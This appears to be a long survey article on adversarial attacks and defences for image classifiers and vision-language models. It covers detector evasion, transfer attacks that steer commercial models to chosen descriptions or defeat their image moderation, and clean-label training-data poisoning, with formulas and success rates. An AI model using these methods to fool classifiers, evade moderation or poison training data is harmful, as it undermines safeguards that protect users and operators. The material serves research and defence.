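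One of the four detectors uses methods for finding hidden messages in pictures. Bryniarski and colleagues had to rebuild it with a different final stage, so that result is less direct than the others. Other defences have failed similarly. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) reports that adaptive attacks defeated seven of nine defences from a 2018 conference and then all thirteen in a 2020 study.

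### A good detector implies a good classifier

There is also a theoretical reason to doubt strong claims about detectors. Tramèr (2022), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, proved that anyone with a robust detector and unlimited computing time can build a classifier that is robust to perturbations half as large.

Here a detector is a classifier that may also refuse to answer. It is robust on a picture x at distance ε if it labels x correctly and, for every altered version within ε, either gives the correct label or refuses. The new classifier works like this:

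1. Run the detector on the incoming picture. If it gives a label, use that label.
2. If it refuses, search the pictures within ε/2 of the incoming one for any that the detector accepts, and use the label it gives.
3. If there is no such picture, guess.

Suppose an attacker has moved x by at most ε/2. If the detector labels the incoming picture straight away, the label is correct, because the picture is within ε of x. If the detector refuses, the search will still find a picture that the detector accepts, because the detector accepts x and x is within ε/2 of the incoming picture. The search may find a picture other than x, but that picture is also within ε/2 of the incoming one and therefore within ε of x, so its label is correct too.

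If a pixel has a value of 100 and ε is 8, the attacker can raise the value to 104. The search then covers 100 to 108, all within 8 of the original value.

The proof also works in the other direction. A classifier that is robust at ε/2 yields a detector that is robust at ε. The detector rejects a picture if the classifier gives a different label to any other picture within ε/2 of it. Both constructions are far too slow to run exactly, because they have to search a region with thousands of dimensions.

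Tramèr set out to check published claims. One CIFAR-10 detector was reported to have 75% robust accuracy at an L2 distance of 2.9, which implies a slow classifier with 75% robust accuracy at 1.45, where the best known classifier reached only 30%. Of 14 published detectors, 12 implied classifiers much more robust than the best in existence. Weak test attacks are a much more likely explanation than a breakthrough in robust classification, since most of the detectors had been tested only against fixed attacks. However, Tramèr treats the reported results as claims about every possible attack, which some of the inventors may not have intended.

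The theorem doesn't rule out useful detectors. A detector can handle perturbations twice as large as a classifier can, and defences with mathematical guarantees come close to that ratio. On CIFAR-10, one detector with such a guarantee has a robust accuracy of 37% at 8/255, while a classifier with one has 39% at 4/255.

A strong detector would also be less surprising if slow classifiers could be much more robust than fast ones. Tramèr doubts that they can, because a lack of training data, rather than computing power, seems to limit robustness. Adversarially trained networks can already resist attacks on all their CIFAR-10 training images, but they fail on new ones. The gains RobustBench models made from synthetic images fit this view.

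The proof doesn't cover adversarial patches, because the usual measure of a patch's size doesn't obey the rule that two steps of ε/2 add up to at most ε. It also concerns the worst possible perturbation, so it doesn't show how well a detector catches attackers who don't search for that perturbation.

### False alarms when attacks are rare

Even a detector that works as claimed can be hard to use. Suppose a service receives 1,000,000 pictures, of which 100 are adversarial, and its detector catches 95% of attacks and raises false alarms on 1% of normal pictures. It flags 95 attacks and 9,999 of the 999,900 normal pictures:

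95 / (95 + 9,999) = 0.94%

Fewer than one alarm in a hundred is correct. At a minute per alarm, reviewers would need 168 hours to find 95 attacks. For half the alarms to be real attacks, the false-alarm rate would have to be about 0.0095%, or one normal picture in 10,500. Many papers set their detectors to a 5% false-alarm rate, which would produce 49,995 false alarms here.

A detector that never raised an alarm would be 99.99% accurate on these pictures while catching no attacks, so accuracy is a misleading measure. Carlini and Wagner recommend reporting at least the share of attacks caught at a 1% false alarm rate.

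How much false alarms matter depends on how the system responds to them. *Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) suggests human review for content moderation, a second identity check for face recognition and a safe stop for self-driving cars. If one input in a hundred raised a false alarm, the extra identity checks would be a nuisance, but a car that stopped for one camera image in a hundred would stop too often to be usable.

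### Detectors from 2025 and 2026

Several recent papers do attack their own detectors, and the detectors' scores usually drop a lot. Many report the AUC, which is the percent chance that a random attacked picture gets a higher alarm score than a random clean one. A perfect detector has an AUC of 100, and random guessing gives 50.

*GeoDetect* (Hasanebrahimi, Huang and colleagues, 2026) looks for pictures whose internal features lie unusually far from those of clean pictures, in models that handle both images and text. On the Flickr30k photographs, its nearest-neighbour score had an AUC of 96 to 100 against attacks on the image features. When the attack also minimised that score, the AUC fell to between 51 and 68. The other main score, which estimates the local dimension of the features, fell from 91–99 to 32–84, but stayed above 83 on another dataset, COCO. The paper describes GeoDetect as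 robust to adaptive attacks, which is hard to accept for the nearest-neighbour score.

*Detecting Adversarial Images through Response Profiles of Vision-Language Models* (Vashagh and Razavi-Far, 2026) compares an image with a fixed set of general text prompts and reduces the similarities to 43 numbers. On CIFAR-10, the AUC was about 99 against ordinary attacks but averaged 79.3 against attacks on the detector. *A Few Large Shifts* (2025) looks for inconsistencies between a network's layers. It reports that the detector alone had a robust accuracy of only 21% to 23% under an adaptive attack, at a 5% false-alarm rate.

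A detector can also be trained against adaptive attacks from the start. In November 2026, the same two researchers, Vashagh and Razavi-Far, published such a method in *Learning to Verify*. It copies the classifier and trains the copy on pictures that attack both networks. The system rejects a picture when the copy assigns too low a probability to the classifier's label. Attacks got past four standard detection scores 97% to 100% of the time, but only 57% of L∞ attacks on CIFAR-10 got past the trained copy.

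That is real progress, although the copy caught just 21.5% of the attacks at a 1% false alarm rate. In the example above, it would find about 22 attacks among 10,000 alarms. It missed 96% of the L2 attacks, but their budget of 3.0 was generous, since a perturbation within 8/255 can have an L2 norm of at most 1.74. The results also pass Tramèr's check, because counting missed attacks, false alarms and ordinary mistakes as errors leaves a robust accuracy of about 30% at 8/255, far below what classifiers achieve at 4/255.

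Zhang and colleagues' simpler detector runs a short attack on each incoming image. Its rule reduces algebraically to rejecting the image if the attack finds a change within the budget that alters the label. An adversarial example always has such a change nearby, because undoing the original attack restores the original label. The method is close to Tramèr's construction of a detector from a classifier, but uses a quick search instead of an exhaustive one.

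On an ordinary CIFAR-10 network, it caught every attack within the budget, and a formal guarantee covered 63% to 83% of them. The difficulty is that normal pictures in an ordinary network also have a change of label nearby:

| L2 budget | Attacks caught | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 100% | 15.3% |
| 0.1 | 100% | 29.5% |
| 0.3 | 100% | 74.8% |
| 0.5 | 100% | 92.7% |

With an adversarially trained classifier, a more elaborate version of the detector had a false alarm rate of 32.2% at a budget of 0.5, down from 93.6%. Most of the improvement comes from making the classifier robust, as expected from the theorem. Zhang and colleagues also ran an adaptive attack that made the wrong label's lead as large as possible. It never got past the detector on CIFAR-10 and succeeded at most 2.8% of the time on ImageNet. A more direct test would be to search for pictures on which the detector's own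 ten-step attack fails.

Other evaluations give less evidence of how a detector would perform against a determined attacker. *Sparse Autoencoders as Plug-and-Play Firewalls for Adversarial Attack Detection in VLMs* (2026) describes tests on familiar data, new data and new attack methods, but none involves an attack on the detector. Corbino (2026), in *A Mimetic Detector for Adversarial Image Perturbations*, measures roughness between neighbouring pixels and illustrates the method on one photograph of peppers. An equally strong but smooth perturbation changed the score by less than 1%, so an attacker who could fool the classifier with smooth changes would probably go unnoticed.

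### When detection is still worth having

Defenders can argue that a detector doesn't have to stop every attacker. Evading the dropout detector on CIFAR-10 required a fivefold increase in distortion, and larger changes are easier for people to see. *Backdoor as Probe* kept 27.2% robust accuracy under the strongest adaptive attack reported, while the undefended model had 0.3%. For visible patches, *SpaNN* (2025) found that attackers who hid the patch from the detector lost effectiveness faster than the detector lost accuracy. The same attack cut two rival detectors' performance far below their published results, though it wasn't designed against them.

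Detection is also easier when the attacker has to learn from the model's answers, because this takes thousands of similar queries. *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks* (2026) presents a detector that looks for such series of queries. Two standard query attacks never succeeded against it on CIFAR-10 or ImageNet. They succeeded against an older detector of the same kind on 35% and 55% of ImageNet pictures, but needed about 23,000 and 41,000 queries on average. An adaptive attack beat the new detector, but only by adding a lot of noise. Watching for repeated queries doesn't help if the attacker prepares a picture on a surrogate model and submits it once.

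Many attackers may also never adapt. The known cases of poisoning outside the laboratory were crude, and people who misuse image classifiers may be no more careful. But none of these papers measures how often real attackers adapt. Six of the ten early defences also did much worse than their inventors had reported, even against a strong attack that was not designed to evade them.

Keeping the detector's weights secret gives limited protection. When Carlini and Wagner attacked a copy of the extra-class detector trained on different MNIST digits, 98% of the resulting adversarial examples also fooled the original, with only 4% more distortion than the same attack needed without a defence. Adapting an attack to a detector now takes little effort. Bryniarski and colleagues' method changes a few lines of a standard attack, and their CIFAR-10 attacks took minutes on a single graphics processor.

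## Perturbed images against commercial vision-language models in 2026

Carlini and Wagner could attack the ten detectors directly because they had the weights. The companies behind GPT-6 Astra, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash don't publish theirs. These are vision-language models, which take a picture and a written request and reply in words. An outsider sees only the reply, with no class scores or gradient. Attackers can still make such a model describe something they chose in advance, often without querying it while they prepare the picture.

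### Matching a target in public encoders

A vision-language model typically starts with an image encoder, a network that turns the picture into lists of numbers called features. A language model then writes the answer from those features. Good encoders, including several versions of CLIP, are free to download, so an attacker can use them as surrogates. The attacker needs a source picture x, a target picture t showing what the model should report, and M public encoders E₁, E₂ and so on. Shahgir, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Random Starts*, write the problem as:

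maximise (1/M) · Σᵢ sim( Eᵢ(x + δ), Eᵢ(t) ) over δ, subject to ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε

Here sim is a measure such as cosine similarity. If x shows a tank and t shows an ambulance, the altered picture still looks like a tank to a person, but its features resemble those of the ambulance.

Zini, Addad and Kapusta (2026), in *Breaking the weakest link to evade vision language models*, attacked four open models using only the models' own encoders, which held 1.6% to 18% of each model's parameters. With a perturbation budget of 0.05, or about 13 steps out of 255, the models stopped describing the original picture at least 93% of the time. Making them describe the target was much harder, even with the right encoder: it worked 41% of the time on Granite-Vision but only 2% of the time on Phi-3.5-Vision.

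An attack on a hidden model also depends on its encoder responding to the same patterns as the surrogates. Networks trained on similar data often respond to similar patterns, but the overlap is only partial. *Where Can We Fool the Model's Mind?* (Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy, 2026) shows ten encoders focusing on different parts of the same picture. Its attack, VISTA, covers parts of the picture, asks an open model about what remains, and concentrates the perturbation where covering changes the answers most. It succeeded up to 93% of the time on GPT-5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.6 without querying them. Querying the victim itself raised the best success rate only to 97%.

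Using several surrogates makes the perturbation depend less on the quirks of any one encoder. In *Pushing the Frontier of Black-Box LVLM Attacks via Fine-Grained Detail Targeting*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) added two encoders of other kinds to a set of CLIP encoders, and the attack's success rate on three GPT-6 models rose by 7 to 14 percentage points. The attack, M-Attack-V2, appeared in February 2026, and an October revision covers newer models.

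### Why overlapping crops disagree

M-Attack, an earlier method from the same group, takes random crops of the source and target images at each step and brings their features closer together. Matching crops puts more of the target's detail into the perturbation than matching whole images does. Two successive source crops often share most of their pixels, but Zhao and colleagues found that the gradients for those shared pixels had a cosine similarity of almost zero.

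They attribute the inconsistent gradients to the way vision transformers divide an image into a fixed grid of square patches and process each patch as a unit. If the patches are 16 pixels wide and the next crop starts three pixels further to the right, every patch loses three columns of pixels on one side and gains three on the other. The encoder then receives different patches and relates them to one another differently, which changes the gradient for any given pixel. The gradients also have sharp spikes, and two spiky patterns hardly overlap when they are slightly misaligned. Even with the target crop held fixed, the similarity between the gradients from two crops fell below 0.1 once their shared area was less than 80% of the area they covered together. ResNet-50, which slides small filters across the image instead of dividing it into patches, gave consistent gradients.

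M-Attack-V2 averages the gradients from several source crops before each step. The gradient from crop k is:

gₖ = μ + ξₖ

The part μ is common to all crops, and ξₖ depends on where crop k happened to fall. Averaging K crops leaves μ unchanged, while the variance of the rest is at most:

σ²/K + ((K − 1)/K) · ρσ²

Here σ² is the variance for a single crop and ρ is the average correlation between the crop-specific parts. If ρ is zero, four crops cut the variance to a quarter. If ρ is 0.1, four crops leave 33% of it and a hundred crops still leave 11%. The same cancellation makes random noise weak against a classifier, but here it helps the attacker by reducing the crop-specific parts. The remaining signal depends less on the exact position of the grid, so it is more likely to work on a hidden model that divides pictures differently.

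Random crops of the target cause another problem, because a crop that shows only background changes the goal of the search. M-Attack-V2 instead alters the target only slightly and adds a few other pictures with similar content. Together, the changes raised the similarity between successive gradients from near zero to about 0.2, which is still low.

Chen, Ouyang and Wu (2026) provide independent evidence for the grid explanation in *SmoothShift*. They shifted attacked images sideways, wrapping the pixels that fell off one edge around to the other. In one example, a shift of three pixels restored the model's correct answer, but a shift of 14 pixels, exactly one patch width for that model, did not. On all three open models they tested, most shifts weakened the attack substantially, but shifts of one or two whole patches weakened it much less.

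### Success rates on six commercial models

Zhao and colleagues paired 100 source pictures with 100 unrelated targets and allowed changes of up to 16/255. GPT-6.1 Sol, also one of the models attacked, scored how well each answer matched the target on a scale from 0 to 1, and a score of at least 0.3 counted as success. The table shows success rates in percent, with the last three columns for M-Attack-V2. The tests at smaller budgets also used 100 pairs.

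| Model | M-Attack, 100 pairs | M-Attack-V2, 100 pairs | 1,000 pairs | 8/255 | 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 40 | 60 | 53 | 44 | 13 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 40 | 61 | 52 | 51 | 20 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 24 | 76 | 61 | 49 | 19 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 88 | 95 | 88 | 69 | 20 |
| Grok 4.7 | 95 | 98 | 97 | 98 | 57 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 85 | 97 | not tested | not tested | not tested |

A threshold of 0.3 seldom counts an unrelated answer as a success. AttackVLM, an older method, scored only 0% to 3% on GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5 in the same test. The threshold does accept loose matches, however. People had also written keywords for each target, and with M-Attack-V2 the answers matched all of them for only 20% of pictures on GPT-6 Astra, 16% on GPT-6.1 Sol and 48% on Claude Sonnet 5.5.

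The results from 100 pairs are rough. In other tests in the same paper with nominally the same settings, GPT-6 Astra's rate was 68% or 69% instead of 60%, and GPT-6 Luna's ranged from 58% to 76%. Commercial models don't always give the same answer to the same input, which may explain part of this variation. The 1,000-pair figures are better estimates, with a standard error of about 1.6 points for the two harder GPT models, compared with about 5 points for 100 pairs. The variation makes it hard to tell how much each component of the attack contributes. Without averaging over crops, success on GPT-6 Luna fell from 58% to 44%, but repeated tests of the full attack differed by more than that.

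The main comparison is much more reliable. M-Attack-V2 beat M-Attack on every model in the table, and with 1,000 pairs it led by 25 to 29 points on the three GPT-6 models.

Newer models aren't reliably harder to fool. M-Attack-V2 succeeded on GPT-5 96% to 100% of the time. OpenAI's models seem to have become more resistant, but the attack's success rate rose from 67% on Claude 3.7 to 97% on Claude Sonnet 5.5. These comparisons are approximate because GPT-4o judged the tests on older models.

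The smaller budgets matter because noise at 16/255 scores poorly on similarity metrics, as the RAID collection showed. At 4/255, the attack mostly fails on the GPT-6 models and Gemini 3.8 Flash but still works more than half the time on Grok 4.7.

### Why 42% flagged isn't the same as 58% invisible

Zhao and colleagues also tested whether people notice the changes. Participants saw 25 altered pictures and 25 clean ones in random order and labelled each "perturbed" or "clean". They flagged 42% of the altered pictures at a budget of 16/255 and 27.4% at 8/255. Zhao and colleagues conclude that 58% of the pictures at 16/255 pass a human check, even when people are looking for perturbations.

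The flagged share alone can't show that. Imagine participants who see no difference at all and call 42% of all pictures perturbed at random. They too would flag 42% of the altered ones. What matters is how often people flag clean pictures, and the study did measure this. Participants labelled 98% of the clean pictures correctly in the 16/255 test and 93.1% in the 8/255 test:

| Budget | Altered pictures flagged | Clean pictures flagged (false alarms) | Correct answers overall |
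|---|---|---|---|
| 16/255 | 42% | 2% | 70% |
| 8/255 | 27.4% | 6.9% | 60% |

At 16/255, people flagged altered pictures 21 times as often as clean ones, so about 95% of the pictures they flagged were altered. They could evidently see the noise in many pictures but were reluctant to say "perturbed" unless fairly sure.

Signal detection theory offers a way to separate what people can see from how willing they are to report it. It assumes that the impression of noise varies from picture to picture along a bell curve, and that the curve for altered pictures is the same shape but shifted upwards by a distance d′, measured in standard deviations. With z converting a percentage into a position on the curve:

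d′ = z(altered pictures flagged) − z(clean pictures flagged)

For 16/255 this is −0.20 + 2.05 = 1.85, and for 8/255 it is −0.60 + 1.48 = 0.88. An observer with the same eyesight who was equally willing to make either kind of mistake would have labelled about 82% of pictures correctly at 16/255 and 67% at 8/255. These figures are rough because they come from group averages and the curves may differ in shape. They still suggest that participants missed many of the changes at 16/255 because they were reluctant to flag pictures, not because they couldn't see the changes. Halving the budget also hid the changes more than the drop from 42% to 27.4% suggests, because participants in the 8/255 test were more willing to flag pictures of any kind.

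A further test compared four attacks at 16/255. Ten participants each saw ten pictures from every attack and were told that half of the 40 were perturbed, although all were. They had to select the 20 that looked most altered. They chose 84% of the pictures from an attack called AnyAttack, 54% from SSA-CWA, 30% from M-Attack and 32% from M-Attack-V2. Because participants had to select half the pictures, these percentages average 50% however visible the noise is. M-Attack-V2 therefore looked cleaner than AnyAttack and about the same as M-Attack, but the test can't show that anyone would overlook its noise.

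### Noticing a glitch and giving the attacker's answer

OpenAI's o3, a 2025 model, can zoom in on part of an image while it reasons about it. M-Attack-V2 succeeded against o3 98% of the time. In some cases o3 described part of the picture as "glitchy", or zoomed in on an area it was uncertain about, and still gave a final answer close to the target. Zhao and colleagues show examples but don't count how often this happened.

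More reasoning doesn't seem to help much. In the same paper, the attack worked on GPT-5 100%, 96% and 99% of the time at low, medium and high reasoning effort. The attack introduced in *One Attack to Fool Them All* (Nie, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) worked on GPT-5.5 64% of the time without reasoning and 70% with high effort. A plausible reason is that extra reasoning in words starts from the same misleading features. The failure of o3 is more surprising, because it had evidence that something was wrong but didn't treat it as a sign that its answer might be incorrect.

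### Stronger attacks from the autumn of 2026

Nie and colleagues released O-Attack in September. Earlier methods mostly match the features in an encoder's last layer. O-Attack matches features in several late layers, because those of public encoders and victim models are sometimes more alike just before the last layer. It also moves the picture towards captions of the target and away from captions of the source.

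With 1,000 pairs and a budget of 16/255, O-Attack succeeded 77.2% of the time on GPT-5.4, compared with 46.5% for M-Attack-V2. Across ten recent models, O-Attack averaged 77.1% and M-Attack-V2 averaged 65.5%. These tests required a score above 0.5, so they are stricter than the ones by Zhao and colleagues. With a budget of 8/255, O-Attack averaged 47.7% and M-Attack-V2 averaged 33.2% across six of the models.

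Nie and colleagues also tested the attack on image moderation, which people have a reason to evade. They asked models whether pictures contained violence, sexual content, illegal activity or shocking material. GPT-5.5 detected 76.3% of the unsafe images before the attack and 9.1% after it. Claude Opus 4.8's detection rate fell from 65.7% to 1.0%.

In November, Shahgir and colleagues tackled the cost of these attacks, which normally start every picture from random noise. Their program, SPARK, learns from about 50,000 pairs of pictures to produce a useful starting perturbation, and an existing attack then refines it. On six open models, 50 steps of refinement worked slightly better than 300 steps from a random start (63.4% against 61.6%). SPARK also strengthened the best existing attack they tested on current commercial models, again with a success threshold of 0.5:

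| Model | Random start | SPARK start | SPARK start, ObjectNet pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 31.9% | 36.8% | 17.3% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 69.1% | 72.1% | 49.6% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 45.5% | 50.7% | 36.1% |

The images behind the middle columns come from ImageNet. Success rates are much lower on ObjectNet, a separate collection, which shows how much the headline figures depend on the images chosen. The perturbation budget matters at least as much. On the open models, a SPARK start followed by refinement succeeded 69.0% of the time at 16/255 but only 25.4% at 8/255.

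### Cleaning the picture before the model sees it

A company could process every incoming picture in the hope of destroying the perturbation. Zhao and colleagues tried JPEG recompression, which discards fine detail, and diffusion-based cleaning, which adds noise to the picture and has an image generator remove it. They tested M-Attack-V2 at 16/255 on older models:

| Treatment | GPT-4o | Claude 3.7 | Gemini 2.5 |
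|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99% | 67% | 97% |
| JPEG recompression | 97% | 68% | 82% |
| Light diffusion cleaning | 72% | 20% | 56% |
| Heavy diffusion cleaning | 7% | 6% | 8% |

Recompression barely helped on two of the three models. Heavy cleaning stopped nearly every attack, but at that strength the generator nearly redraws the picture. The test measured only attack success, so it doesn't show how many of the details a user might ask about, such as small print on a label, would survive.

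Attackers can also prepare for some changes to the picture. In *Visual-Invariance-Augmented Feature Optimal Alignment for Transferable Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs*, Jia, Qin and colleagues (2026) vary the picture's brightness and colour balance while searching for a perturbation, to help it survive such changes and rely less on the quirks of the surrogate models.

SmoothShift, the defence that Chen and colleagues built on their shifting experiment, needs much less computation than diffusion cleaning. It smooths neighbouring pixels slightly and then shifts, rotates or rescales the picture to disturb its alignment with the patch grid. On questions about text in photographs, an attack at 4/255 cut the accuracy of the open model LLaVA-1.5 from 48.6% to 10.9%. SmoothShift brought it back to 42.4%, and lowered accuracy on clean pictures by less than three points. That attack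 was not adapted to the defence, but Chen and colleagues also report some benefit against attacks that were.

Their eight test attacks did not include M-Attack-V2, and they ran SmoothShift only on open models. A small shift would probably be less effective against M-Attack-V2, which already averages over crops aligned differently with the grid.

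## Poison Frogs: correctly labelled training images that cause one chosen error

The attacks on commercial models all alter the picture the model classifies, which an attacker can't always do. A retailer who wants a spam filter to block a competitor's emails can't edit those emails, and security guards would stop someone wearing an accessory designed to fool the face-recognition camera. *Poison Frogs! Targeted Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks* (Shafahi, Huang and colleagues, 2018) describes an attack for such cases that poisons the training data instead. It makes the trained network mislabel one chosen picture, the target, without altering that picture.

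Every poisoned picture is correctly labelled, so the attacker doesn't have to control the labelling. They would only need to post the pictures online and wait for someone to collect them.

### Feature collision

The last layer of a network computes class scores as weighted sums of the previous layer's outputs, which we call the features f(x) of a picture x. Suppose the attacker wants the network to label t, a picture of an aeroplane, as a frog. If some training picture p had exactly the same features as t, the last layer would give both pictures the same scores, whatever its weights. Training the network to label p as a frog would then make it label t as a frog too.

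The match can be approximate. Let v be the weights for "frog" minus the weights for "aeroplane". The margin by which "frog" outscores "aeroplane" differs between the two pictures by at most ‖v‖ · ‖f(p) − f(t)‖, so the target gets the frog label if the poison's margin exceeds this bound.

People must also see a frog in p, or they would label it something else. The attacker therefore starts from a real photograph of a frog, the base image b, and solves:

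p = the x that minimises ‖f(x) − f(t)‖² + β‖x − b‖²

The first term is small when x has nearly the same features as the target, and the second is small when x looks like the base. A larger β keeps the picture closer to the original frog but leaves its features further from the aeroplane's. Each round of the search takes a gradient step on the first term, which gives x̂, and then moves every pixel part of the way back towards the base:

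x = (x̂ + λβb) / (1 + λβ)

Here λ is the step size. If a pixel is 100 in the base image and the gradient step has raised it to 110, a λβ of 0.25 moves it back to 108.

A network trained on clean data would classify p as an aeroplane, so p is an ordinary adversarial example. The attacker puts it in the training set instead of feeding it to the trained network.

### How one point moves the boundary

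Suppose each picture has only two features, f₁ and f₂, and training finds the straight boundary with the widest gap between the classes. Two frogs at (1, 3) and (1, 5) and two aeroplanes at (5, 1) and (5, 5) give the vertical boundary f₁ = 3. The target is an aeroplane at (4.1, 6), on the correct side of the line.

The attacker adds one poison at (4, 6) with the correct label, "frog". The vertical line would put it on the wrong side, so the boundary turns by 45 degrees and becomes the line f₁ − f₂ + 1 = 0. In the table, a negative score means "frog" and a positive score means "aeroplane".

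| Picture | Features | Score before, f₁ − 3 | Score after, f₁ − f₂ + 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frog | (1, 3) | −2 | −1 |
| Frog | (1, 5) | −2 | −3 |
| Aeroplane | (5, 1) | 2 | 5 |
| Aeroplane | (5, 5) | 2 | 1 |
| Poison (a frog) | (4, 6) | 1 | −1 |
| Target (an aeroplane) | (4.1, 6) | 1.1 | −0.9 |

The new boundary is right about every training picture, including the poison, and wrong about the target.

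### Retraining only the last layer

Developers with little data often take a pretrained network and retrain only its last layer on their own pictures. Shafahi and colleagues attacked this set-up first. They used InceptionV3, a public network trained on ImageNet, with 900 photographs of dogs and 900 of fish. For each of 1,099 test photographs, they made one poison image and retrained the last layer.

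The attack worked all 1,099 times, with a median confidence of 99.6% in the wrong label. Test accuracy started at 99.5% and fell by an average of 0.2 percentage points. The boundary turned by an average of 23 degrees, as the two-feature example suggests. A version that changed no pixel value by more than 2 steps out of 255 also succeeded every time. Laidlaw and colleagues found that changes that small are very hard to see.

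The set-up partly explains the perfect score. The last layer had 2,048 features and only 1,801 training pictures to fit, so it could fit every label, including the poison's. The attacker also knew the frozen layers exactly, which is realistic only if the victim uses a public network.

### Training the whole network

A single poison image fails when training can change every layer of the network. Shafahi and colleagues tested this by taking a small version of AlexNet already trained on CIFAR-10 and training it for ten more passes through the training data with the poison added. The decision boundary in the final layer hardly moved. The early layers changed instead, moving the poison's features back among those of the frogs while the target's features stayed among those of the aeroplanes.

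This explains the gap between the two results. A frozen network gives the poison and the target nearly the same features, so training can fit the poison's label only by moving the decision boundary past both. The attack depends on this flaw in the features, and training the features as well repaired it. The network can then learn to separate the two images, which is easy because one looks like a frog and the other like an aeroplane.

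Poison Frogs made the repair harder by blending a faint copy of the target into each base image before optimising it, and by using about 50 poisons made from different bases. With 50 poisons, the network classified the target bird as a dog about 60% of the time. For aeroplane targets, the success rate was 53% for randomly chosen images and 70% for those the network classified with the least confidence.

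These poisons are much less subtle. At the usual opacity of 30%, a target pixel of 200 laid over a base pixel of 100 gives 130, a change of 30 steps. Shafahi and colleagues say that the overlay is often hard to recognise in CIFAR-10's small images, but they admit that the frogs don't always look clean, and they didn't test whether people notice the overlay. A labeller who never sees the original would probably still label the image "frog".

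### Matching the gradient instead of the features

Feature collision needed the victim's network, and that network had to be mostly trained already. *Transferable Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Deep Neural Nets* (2019) addressed the first limitation with the convex polytope attack, which surrounds the target in feature space with several poisons so that the attack can carry over to unknown networks. *MetaPoison* (2020) was the first clean-label attack to work on deep networks trained from random weights. It simulates a few steps of the victim's training to calculate how each pixel would affect the result, and repeats this for many networks. The whole process takes as much computation as thousands of passes through the training data.

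Geiping, Fowl and colleagues (2020), in *Witches' Brew*, found a much cheaper way. If the attacker could simply add the target to the training set with the wrong label y′, the victim's own training would do the rest, because each step would follow the gradient of L(t, y′; w) downhill. The attacker can't do that, but can make correctly labelled poisons whose combined gradient points the same way:

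minimise 1 − cos( ∇w L(t, y′; w), Σᵢ ∇w L(xᵢ + δᵢ, yᵢ; w) ) over δ, subject to ‖δᵢ‖∞ ≤ ε

Here cos is the cosine similarity of the two gradients. Their directions matter because a training step of size η along −h changes the loss on the mislabelled target by about −η(g · h), where g is the first gradient and h is the second. In a network with two weights, let g be (3, 4) and η be 0.01. If h is (4, 3), the step lowers that loss by about 0.24 and brings the network closer to predicting the attacker's label. If h is (4, −3), g · h is 0 and the step barely changes the loss.

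The attacker computes all this with one set of weights from a network already trained on clean data, whereas the victim starts from random weights that change throughout training. The gradients are not guaranteed to stay aligned, so the evidence for the method is experimental. In one experiment, the training gradient pointed away from the attacker's goal throughout training on clean data, but slightly towards it throughout training on poisoned data. The poisons must also work despite the random crops and flips that most developers apply to their training images. On CIFAR-10, these changes cut the attack's success rate from 100% to 32.5%, but it recovered to 91.25% when the attacker applied similar changes while making the poisons.

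On ImageNet, changing pixel values by at most 8/255 in 0.05% of the training images made a newly trained ResNet-18 mislabel the target image 80% of the time. Making the poisoned images took less than four hours on one graphics processor, whereas *MetaPoison* would have taken over 500 days. Each experiment used only about ten targets, so the success rates are rough.

All the poisons come from the class that the attacker wants the target to join, so they make up a larger share of that class than of the whole training set. ImageNet has 1,000 classes, so an average class holds 0.1% of the pictures, and poisoning 0.05% of the pictures means altering about half of one class. On CIFAR-10, which has 10 classes, poisoning the usual 1% means altering a tenth of one class.

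Geiping and colleagues also uploaded a poisoned ImageNet to Google's Cloud AutoML, a service that trains a model without revealing its design. With a larger limit of 32/255 on the change to each pixel, the attacker's label was the model's top prediction in one of five runs and among its top five in every run.

### The attacks on equal terms

Each of these papers used its own network, training method and perturbation limit. In *Just How Toxic is Data Poisoning?* (2020), Schwarzschild, Goldblum and colleagues repeated the experiments and then changed one condition at a time. Feature collision succeeded 92% of the time in conditions close to its original setting. Its success rate fell to 51% when training included random crops and flips, and to 7% when the researchers mirrored the target image. Such an attack would be of little use for making a camera system misclassify a real car, since no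 two photographs of the car are the same.

Some of the poison images were also visibly altered. Feature collision, which didn't strictly limit the change, made one cat unrecognisable, and the convex polytope attack, which allowed pixel changes of up to 25.5/255, produced a very noisy aeroplane.

The researchers then set up a common test with random targets and a limit of 8/255. The table gives success rates in percent. In the two "last layer" columns, the victim trains only that layer, on 2,500 CIFAR-10 pictures, 25 of them poisons. Bullseye polytope, a later version of the convex polytope attack, puts the target near the centre of the poisons.

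| Attack | Last layer, known network | Last layer, unknown network | CIFAR-10, from scratch | TinyImageNet, from scratch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature collision | 22 | 7 | 1.3 | 4 |
| Convex polytope | 33 | 7 | 0.7 | 0 |
| Bullseye polytope | 85 | 8.5 | 2.3 | 44 |
| Gradient matching | not tested | not tested | 26 | 32 |

Feature collision's success rate fell from 100% to 22%, which fits the explanation of its earlier success. The last layer of ResNet-18, the known network here, has only 512 features with which to fit 2,500 images, so training can leave a poison image on the wrong side of the boundary. Knowing the network matters even more, because no attack on an unknown frozen network reached a 10% success rate on CIFAR-10.

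Gradient matching's 26% success rate is an average over three network designs. When Geiping and colleagues ran this test themselves, the attack succeeded 45% of the time on the design they had used to make the poisons and 8% of the time on VGG11, a very different design. Making the poisons with six networks, two of each design, raised the VGG11 rate to 35%.

### Which targets are easy

An average over random targets also hides how much the attack's success varies between them. *Are Targeted Data Poisoning Attacks as Effective as We Think?* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) used gradient matching to try to get 100 CIFAR-10 aeroplane images misclassified as each of the nine other classes, with eight trials for each combination of image and class. The average success rate was 79%. The attack succeeded in all eight trials for 59% of the combinations, and in less than 40% of trials for 17% of them.

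That average is three times the benchmark's 26%. Xu and colleagues tested the attack only on the network design that the attacker knew, and trained it for 40 passes instead of 200, which may explain much of the difference.

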